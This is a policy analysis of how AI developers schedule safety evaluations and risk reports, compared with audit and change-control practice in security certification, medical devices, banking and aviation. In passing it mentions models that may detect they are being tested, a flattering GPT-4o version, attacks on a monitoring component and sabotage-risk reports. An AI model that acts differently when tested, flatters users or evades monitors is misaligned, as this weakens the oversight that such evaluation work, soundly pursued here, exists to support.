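Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute was meant to stop a model from passing a dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic designed its tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model first triggers a warning at effective compute *E*, the dangerous level is about 6*E*. A model tested just below *E* passes, and its next test, at just under 4*E*, triggers the warning. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of about 1.5 before reaching 6*E*, which gives the evaluators time to finish their work. If tests came only after every eightfold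 increase, the model could pass 6*E* before its next test.

This reasoning is sound only if the buffer is sixfold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

The three-month limit covered improvements that effective compute leaves out, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools. Anthropic later explained that it measured these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Some of them can make a model more capable without changing its weights, so a time limit makes sense even for a frozen version.

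Anthropic gives an example in which computing and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A fixed evaluation interval of three or six months would end before then. The fourfold threshold therefore matters mainly when a single new model has much more effective compute than the last one.

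In a December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to evaluate its models after every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed, in its first Frontier Safety Framework from May 2024, to evaluate after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These differences suggest that developers had no firm basis for choosing a particular interval.

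### Three days late

In its review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay let its teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal, called the old definition of the interval ambiguous and extended the interval to six months.

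The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced the three-month evaluation interval with a longer one. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods. Its own record supports this, since some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without them, a test may understate what a model can do, and that is a worse problem than finishing a good test three days late.

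Anthropic exceeded its limit on the time between evaluations by three days, or about 3%, and responded by doubling the limit. In this report's terms, the previous evaluations were expired for those three days. Nobody outside the company could have prevented the change to the limit, and outsiders might never have known about the overrun if Anthropic had not reported it.

The second version also changed the timing of evaluations. Anthropic would first run a short preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The company then aimed to finish the comprehensive tests and decide what to do within about a month. Otherwise, no more testing was necessary, though the executive responsible for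 the policy could still order it.

Because this rule compared each model with the last fully assessed one, Anthropic could not avoid new tests indefinitely by making a series of small updates. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic's leaders to revisit and re-approve the stricter set of safeguards at least once a year after first approving it.

### Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. It had already tried such reports on a smaller scale. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the state of risk in the summer of 2025, whose stated scope included Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In February 2026, shortly after releasing Opus 4.6, it published a separate report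 on that model's sabotage risk.

Anthropic (2026) partly attributed the change to the limits of its evaluations. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high either. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A fixed schedule of tests is of little use in these conditions.

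Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, in force since 8 July 2026, gives each Risk Report a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must include every model that was publicly deployed on that date. It must also include internal models that could pose much greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. It introduced the coverage date so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice.

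The interval now limits the time between reports rather than between tests. Each report must present evidence about every model it covers, but the policy does not require new evaluations. The information can also become older than the interval. If a report's information is 30 days old at publication and the next report appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on information almost seven months old.

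Anthropic used nearly all the time it had before publishing its second report on 14 August 2026, 171 days after the first. The report's coverage date was 15 July, the earliest that the 30-day rule allows. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Opus 5. The August report also predates Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so readers have to consult the system cards for those models. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

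### Analyses between reports

As an exception, Anthropic promised in version 3.0 of the policy to discuss how a newly released model affected the risk analysis if the model was significantly more capable than any in the most recent Risk Report. It also promised to do this for an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant additional risks.

Anthropic revised the rules for these off-cycle updates in version 3.3, in May 2026. It now compares a public release with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. This avoids repeating work but allows a chain of comparisons, because each system card that analyses the risks of a slightly more capable model moves the baseline forward. The periodic report sets a time limit on this chain, whereas the earlier fourfold rule limited how far a model could move from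 the baseline.

For internal models, the 30 days start on the date Anthropic determines that the model poses much greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

A dispute over when Anthropic had to publish a risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview depended on such wording. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and described it as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. It published a system card and a separate risk analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the same day. But several large companies had already been using the model for weeks under a limited access programme. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the April release to some 40 more organisations was a public deployment, the earlier release was too, and the discussion was due when that release began.

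The internal deadline is less certain, according to the post, because it is not clear when Anthropic recognised the extra risk. Anthropic had begun using the model internally around 24 February, so the analysis would have been due by 26 March if it had recognised the risk that day. Anthropic might also respond that neither release was public, since it never offered the model to everyone.

The argument about external access seems stronger, because a company with partial access can still misuse a model or suffer from its mistakes. Anthropic's analysis was thorough when it came, so the harm was probably small. But a deadline tied to "public deployment" has no fixed date when a company releases a model in stages. A rule tied to the first use by anyone outside the company would be easier to check.

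IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic also added a check tied to an event, a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before staff may use the model more widely as an agent. Unlike a report every six months, this check always comes before the exposure it is meant to control.

### The case for reporting on all models together

A system card describes a model at release, and a company has little reason to revisit it after moving on to the next model. A periodic report makes the company review its old conclusions, which can become outdated even if the model's weights don't change. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic first gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. In the August Risk Report, it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic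 explained in its card for Mythos 5.1 that this reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A more serious revision concerned the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. If an assessment assumed that filters were on when they were off, it was partly wrong from the start, and "withdrawn" describes that part better than "stale". A new model's system card might never have revealed this.

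Periodic reports also cover models that the public cannot use. According to thezvi, the August report describes an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to keep for its own use. A policy that required reports only at product launches would not cover this model. Periodic reports can also cover changes outside the model itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, mentions a bug that weakened one protection against copying Fable 5's abilities for a few days on one deployment surface.

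Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider the reports valuable, especially for what they reveal about internal models and the company's reasons for proceeding. They mainly criticise the system for still relying largely on self-reporting. Anthropic judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. They say Anthropic could do more to help create organisations able to review such reports. Version 3.2 later let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

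In a voluntary outside review, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research. It published two versions of the review in May, one on the text it had received and one anticipating changes to the public text. A review, like an evaluation, applies to a particular version. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the company's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. An outside review can therefore show that a report published on time has little evidence for one of its main conclusions.

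Critics also doubt how firm any of these commitments are. Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complain that Anthropic employees had presented the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the rules changed four times between the first Risk Report and the second.

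On balance, periodic reports are useful alongside evaluations of individual models but are a poor replacement for them. They catch errors in old assessments and changes that aren't tied to a single release, but they come out too slowly to be useful to someone buying a model released last week. Anthropic still publishes system cards, so in practice readers have both, but the policy's schedule now guarantees less about any one version than the fourfold rule did.

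### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved away from fixed evaluation intervals. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it. Another example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

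The framework treats incremental updates separately. It covers an update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output) if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Like the capability trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose, this criterion is circular unless the developer runs a screening test first. The wording also focuses on capability, but the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew the same month was dangerous for reasons other than unexpected capability.

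OpenAI promised to publish its results for major deployments, including the scope of the tests and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. Its framework sets no maximum time between evaluations of a deployed model.

Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another one if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This duty ends when Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one, so older models that customers still use have no scheduled assessment, as under the EU Code's six-month rule. Google committed to informing governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It usually publishes results in model cards, its name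 for system cards, and in separate reports on some major models.

Both companies therefore let an evaluation of an unchanged model stand indefinitely. That would be reasonable for a capability score if testing methods also stayed the same, but they change. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, kept a time limit. It provides for a preliminary capability assessment at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

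### Missing cards, late cards and addenda

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to API customers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. This position was defensible under the framework that OpenAI published on 15 April, because an update that does not advance the frontier may need no new evaluation. But customers building products on GPT-4.1 had no report of its safety tests at release, and a model that does not advance the frontier can still refuse harmful requests less reliably than its predecessor. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a web page with safety results for several models and promised to update the page over time.

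Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelling it experimental although the public could use it. The company published the model card about three weeks later. Until then, no assessment had been published, so users could not check whether the model had been assessed. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments.

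An addendum is often a better response to a model update than a new system card. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, published on 27 October, compared the new version with the 15 August version and identified both by date, so readers could see exactly which results had changed. For the 24 days before the addendum appeared, however, the published card described a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default.

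Companies also amend their documents to correct mistakes, and some corrections affect what the evidence covers. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6. Two days later, it clarified in the *Alignment Risk Update* that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who read only the first version would have thought the monitoring was better tested than it was. Dated change logs show these corrections, but only to people who return to the document.

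### When an interval runs out

None of these policies specifies what label a model or its evaluation carries once an interval has passed, or requires a company to stop serving a model merely because a report is overdue. Anthropic comes closest to accountability for a missed date. Under version 3.4 of its policy, staff can report violations, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and an outside party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. The company may publicly disclose a violation that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to.

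Under version 2.2, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. Other developers could extend this rule from inadequate evidence to overdue evidence, with a short grace period so that a three-day delay would not disrupt the service.

Adding a label would take much less work, because a Risk Report already has a publication date, a coverage date and a deadline for its successor. Anthropic could label the August report as covering models deployed by 15 July 2026 and expiring on 14 February 2027. It could also list later models that the report does not cover, as the 2025 pilot did.

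| Policy | What triggers an evaluation or report | Longest interval | What the company publishes | Stated consequence of a missed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or elapsed time | Three months | Evaluation results after release, where possible | None specific; the board hears of deficiencies each quarter |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Six months, plus about a month to finish | Key materials, without sensitive details | None specific |
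| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Elapsed time, or a significantly more capable model | Six months between Risk Reports | Risk Reports with redactions, and analyses of some individual models | None specific; internal reporting and a roughly annual outside review |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment or an unexpected gain in capability | None | Results for major deployments | No date to miss |
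| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | First external deployment, or a later version with materially greater capabilities | None | Model cards and some separate reports, in practice | No date to miss |

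## Periodic audits and change control in other regulated fields

The developers' policies do not specify what happens when an evaluation is overdue or who checks a model that has changed since its last evaluation. Other regulated fields handle these matters with periodic audits and change control. A periodic audit is a scheduled check of an organisation or product, whether or not anything has changed. Change control is a review of each modification to determine whether the existing approval still holds.

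Periodic audits and change control each catch problems that the other misses. Suppose an auditor visited Larch's developer every January. If the developer rewrote the instructions in March, the hospital would not learn of it for ten months, whereas change control would have flagged the rewrite before the new instructions went live. But a newly published attack does not trigger change control, because the developer has modified nothing. An auditor who tries current attacks would find the weakness at the next visit.

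### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning how it identifies risks, chooses protective measures (controls), checks that they work and corrects failures. The certificate does not mean that any particular product is secure. Private firms called certification bodies carry out the audits.

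An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the auditor returns in each of the two years after certification for a lighter audit. The auditor reviews the main clauses of the standard but tests only a sample of the controls. According to the Secure Controls Framework's *What are ISO 27001 surveillance audit requirements?*, the auditor also looks at known failures to meet the standard and at changes in the organisation. If the auditor tests a different third of the controls each year, a control that fails just after certification could go unexamined until the next full audit.

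Certified organisations must also keep their controls working between audits and tell the certification body about major changes to the management system. ISO's rules for certification bodies (ISO, 2024) have separate clauses on special audits and on suspending a certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope. The certificate normally stays valid while the certification body looks into a change.

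Reducing the scope would be a useful option for AI evaluations. If one of a company's data centres no longer meets the standard, the certification body can remove it from the certificate and leave the rest in force. After Larch's March update, an evaluator could likewise strike out the refusal rate and keep the other results.

### Letters that cover the gap between SOC 2 reports

Many cloud companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes the company's controls over security and related matters. In a "Type 2" report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a past period, often a year. The report has no expiry date. An accurate report on 2025 remains accurate, but a customer who reads it in March 2026 wants to know whether the controls work now, and the next report may be a year away.

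Companies cover the gap after a SOC 2 reporting period with a bridge letter. Bright Defense's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?* describes it as a statement, signed by management, on whether the controls have materially changed since the period ended. After a report on January to December 2025, for instance, a letter could cover January to March 2026. In the sample letter in CompliancePoint's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*, the company also denies any breach that would make the report less reliable, gives the dates of its next audit, and states that the letter is its own assertion and provides no formal assurance.

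Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* notes that the American accountants' institute, which sets the terms for SOC reports, has no requirements for bridge letters in its guidance. Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* is an example for a related type of report, on controls that affect customers' financial accounts. Salesforce signs a letter for its Data Cloud service at the end of each quarter and does not write individual letters for customers.

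A bridge letter is weak evidence because the company is describing itself. But a manager has to ask what has changed and sign the answer, and a false statement to customers can have legal consequences. Larch's developer could have written at the end of March that it had changed the chat product's instructions since the January tests and had not repeated the refusal test. That would have given the hospital the one fact it had no way of discovering in August. Quarterly letters would be too slow for a model sold for only eight weeks, but monthly letters would take little more work.

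### Change plans agreed in advance for medical software

A US manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. This is slow for software that its makers want to retrain regularly, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress explicitly authorised the practice in 2022 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*), although the FDA had already accepted some plans.

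The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA's first final version (2024) explains in detail what a plan should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining, the tests and the pass marks for each change, and how users will learn about it.
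- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A plan can include only changes that keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA generally expects the medical conditions and patients on the label to stay the same too. The changes must be specific enough to test, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA may treat the device as illegal to sell, which could lead to seizure or a court order.

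The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two such phones after testing them, but needs a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the program directly to patients instead of their doctors. Larch's web access in July resembles the heat-sensing camera because it gave the model a kind of input the original tests had not covered.

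In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that monitors intensive-care patients. The old version could only detect instability as it began, but the new one can unexpectedly predict it. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add this claim to the label. A language model developer would need a stricter rule, because an unexpected ability to help with dangerous viruses matters even if the developer never advertises it. A change plan for Larch should therefore include upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as lower limits on performance.

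The plan also fixes the method of testing. In a third example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but cannot use the reference standard the plan specified for judging the results, so it needs a new submission. Without this rule, a company whose product failed one test could look for another that it passed.

Several rules limit the gradual drift that device equivalence otherwise allows. The FDA recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version. A manufacturer that wants to show its product is equivalent to another company's device with a change plan must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. It can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

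In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The forum expects that manufacturers will usually need a new authorisation to revise a plan, though some countries may allow minor revisions. It recommends version numbers so that everyone knows which plan the regulator approved.

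The FDA recommends that the label of a device with a change plan mention the plan, describe the changes made so far and give the device's current performance, so that users can follow what happens to it. A version that follows the plan is authorised from the day of its release. While a change outside the plan awaits review, the manufacturer keeps selling the old version.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, in a different sample that covered only 2024 authorisations. The study Eglovitch describes did not establish why so few manufacturers use the plans. One plausible reason is that a company has to know, when it first applies, what it will want to change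 later.

### One update under a change plan

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, provides an example of such an update. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when lung capacity is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

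The change plan had specified in advance that the new version could be at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The results were well within that limit.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

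The data are compatible with the new version being up to 1.2 points worse on the first measure, but not 10 points worse. The two versions agreed on about 290 of the 300 patients. The update also had to meet the same fixed minimum standards as the original, which limits how much small losses can add up over a series of updates.

The study shows that the update did no serious harm, but not that the program works well. Both versions missed more than half of the patients with the disease, although they did better on the high-quality scans for which the manufacturer intends the program. A 10-point margin would also be far too wide for some AI safety questions. If a developer allowed its model's refusal rate for harmful requests to fall 10 points, from 96% to 86%, the model would answer 14 in 100 such requests instead of 4.

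Even so, Larch's developer could have copied the method in May. It would have needed the January questions, a written plan for retraining on programming tasks, and limits set in advance for all three results.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a loan. Each bank validates its own models, and no outside body certifies them. The staff who validate them are independent enough of the developers to criticise their work and influential enough to have it changed. Government supervisors then examine how well the bank manages the risk of using the models.

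On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors rescinded their main 2011 guidance on model risk, along with other documents (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The 2011 guidance had told banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, sets no interval and has no separate rule for material changes. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the model changes, and practical limits such as the available data. Bank supervisors dropped the fixed schedule within two months of Anthropic's decision to stop scheduling evaluations of individual models.

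The guidance still describes how a bank can notice that an old validation no longer holds. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares a model's estimates with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would fail and 5% did, the bank may have to recalibrate or replace the model. Banks also monitor changes in customers, products and markets, because a model that worked in a boom may fail in a recession even if nobody has changed it. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider extra analysis first.

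Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the guidance makes an exception for cases such as an urgent business need. The bank may then use the model before validation is complete if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations, informs the people concerned and adds suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring its performance more closely. Similar controls would suit urgent repairs to AI products. For example, Larch's developer could review a sample of blocked and answered requests every day until the tests of an emergency filter were finished.

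The guidance also covers banks that, like the hospital, rely on somebody else's model. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but it should still learn how the model works and performs, and compare the model's results with real outcomes.

The main weakness is enforcement. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if managing models poorly leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A bank that has not checked a model for three years has therefore missed no official deadline. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

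### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, an aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new design. The certificate confirms that the design meets the safety requirements. It has no expiry date, so its reliability depends on change control. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or handling, and the manufacturer can approve it using a method the FAA has accepted. All other changes are major and need the FAA's approval. For a large redesign, the manufacturer usually applies to amend the existing certificate, and the FAA concentrates on the changed parts and whatever they affect. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the FAA would have to re-examine almost the entire design. The old design stays approved during the review.

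The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX as a new member of the 737 family in March 2017. The MAX had larger engines, placed further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited the software to moving the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the updated software.

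The assessments relied on an estimate of how fast pilots would react. If pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter a failure, aviation rules may class it as catastrophic, which requires specific safeguards in the design. Boeing decided that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within 4 seconds, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category. But one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in an early simulator session, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about those early trials. Raising the limit also made MCAS stronger and gave pilots less time before the aircraft became hard to control, so the estimate needed rechecking.

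A congressional committee that reviewed Boeing's records found that the company did not share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA, presented the software as a modification of an existing system, and dismissed employees' concerns that it relied on a single sensor (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor made MCAS push an aircraft's nose down until it crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

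The Boeing 737 MAX was certified, and Boeing had a safety assessment for its MCAS function, but the assessment described a weaker version than the one in the aircraft. In the terms used for AI models, the strengthened MCAS was unassessed, which was hard to notice because the name stayed the same. A developer could make the same mistake by testing an AI agent with permission to read a customer's files and later letting it delete them, under the same product name and system card.

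The FAA was also slow to change the aircraft's status. After the first crash, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, which came 132 days after the first, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Since December 2020, US law has required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any design change that would materially alter the information they have submitted about such systems.

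An annual audit of Boeing might have found the missing reassessment, but only if the auditor had happened to examine that change. A rule that automatically reopened the assessment when the stabiliser limit rose would have been more reliable, and such a rule is easy to write for a quantity measured in degrees.

### The four fields compared

| Field | What the approval covers | How long it lasts | What a change triggers | Status in the meantime |
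|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | An organisation's management system | Three years, with annual visits | Notice of major changes, and possibly a special audit | Normally valid, unless the certification body suspends it |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Controls during a past period | No expiry date | Disclosure in the next report or a bridge letter | Old report plus management's word |
| US medical software | A device for an intended use | No fixed term | Tests under the change plan, or a new submission | Old version stays on sale until the change qualifies |
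| US bank models | No outside approval; the bank validates | No fixed interval since April 2026 | Review in proportion to the change and the risk | Use under extra controls where the need is urgent |
| US aircraft | A design | No expiry date | FAA approval for major changes | Old design stays approved, unless the FAA grounds it |

Each of these fields combines periodic checks with change control. Information security has a three-year cycle, but certified organisations must also manage changes as they occur. Aircraft designs do not expire, but airlines inspect individual aircraft on a schedule. The register of cryptographic modules combines fixed expiry dates with rules for modified products. These fields therefore offer precedents for reviewing AI systems after changes as well as on a schedule.

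### How far AI is different

The most obvious difference is how often AI models are released. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted four new models from Google in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. At that pace, Google would release about 90 models during the three-year life of an ISO 27001 certificate, about 30 between one annual audit visit and the next, and about 12 during the 151 days of a typical FDA review of a machine-learning device. By contrast, Fibresolve's manufacturer obtained authorisation in 2024 and published its comparison of the second version in July 2026.

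The figure of 90 is an illustration, not a forecast. Google was launching a new generation of models in those weeks, and some of the releases were variants for different customers rather than successive replacements. The comparison is also inexact because the certificate covers a company's way of working, while the releases are products. Cloud companies with SOC 2 reports may change their software many times a day, so their auditors test the process for approving changes instead of every change. The same approach could work for AI and would show whether a developer follows its own release rules, but it would give the hospital no evidence about larch-0512.

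Breadth of use is harder to deal with. A medical device can have a change plan because its intended use limits what the regulator has to consider. Fibresolve answers one question about one disease, and its makers can count the wrong answers. Larch writes computer code, gives medical advice and drafts letters, and an update that improves one of these may worsen another that nobody thought to test. The problem is smaller for a buyer with a specific purpose. A hospital that wants Larch only to summarise patients' records can define that use, set pass marks and repeat the test after each update, as a bank does with a model it has bought.

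AI safety tests also go out of date faster than medical ones. Fibresolve's 300-patient test set was still useful two years after the FDA's authorisation, because the disease had not changed and the second version was only slightly better than the first. A test can become too easy for AI models within a year, and the models may detect that they are being tested. Medicine has a milder form of the problem. The FDA asks manufacturers how newer data will supplement or replace older data, since patients and standards of care change. It also wants test data kept separate from training data so that a program cannot learn the answers.

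Other fields have had longer to agree on what counts as failure. Aviation has severity categories, and a bank can compare predicted and actual losses. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no comparable record, because the aim is to prevent the outcome that would show whether the prediction was right. But even a settled standard depends on accurate figures. Boeing satisfied the clear 10-second rule with an estimate of 4 seconds, which its own simulator trial had contradicted.

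Companies do much of the testing in all of these fields, although critics often object when AI developers test their own products. Fibresolve's manufacturer compared its own two versions, banks validate their own models, and the FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees. AI differs in regulators' power to stop a product or a change. The FDA can refuse a change plan and the FAA can ground an aircraft, and both agencies had these powers before these products went on sale. The EU only recently acquired comparable powers over general-purpose models, and developers do not need approval before releasing a new model there. The 737 MAX shows that such powers do not help much if the company controls what the regulator knows.

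### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt these methods. It proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a sound test of one model gives little evidence about the company's release process or its protection against theft. Miles Brundage heads an institute that promotes such audits, and the paper's many other contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

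To keep the findings up to date, auditors would match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes:

- They would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- Events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review.
- Automated monitoring would continuously watch the things that change fastest, such as a model's configuration and its behaviour through the programming interface.

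The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would fit the first of these but could not replace the other two.

Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define which changes are material. If a condition failed, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had reviewed it. By contrast, the January report on Larch stayed on the developer's website unchanged because nobody had the job of marking it. Companies would be expected to warn auditors of coming changes, though Brundage and colleagues also caution auditors against overreacting to them.

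The paper describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors can see and how long their conclusions stay valid. It calls its cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the audit | Estimated cost | How auditors deal with later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Conclusions go out of date quickly |
| 2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Auditors check that the deployed system is the one they examined |
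| 3, high | Several years of access | Several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring; certificates downgrade automatically after material changes |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | As level 3, with proof from secure hardware and unannounced inspections |

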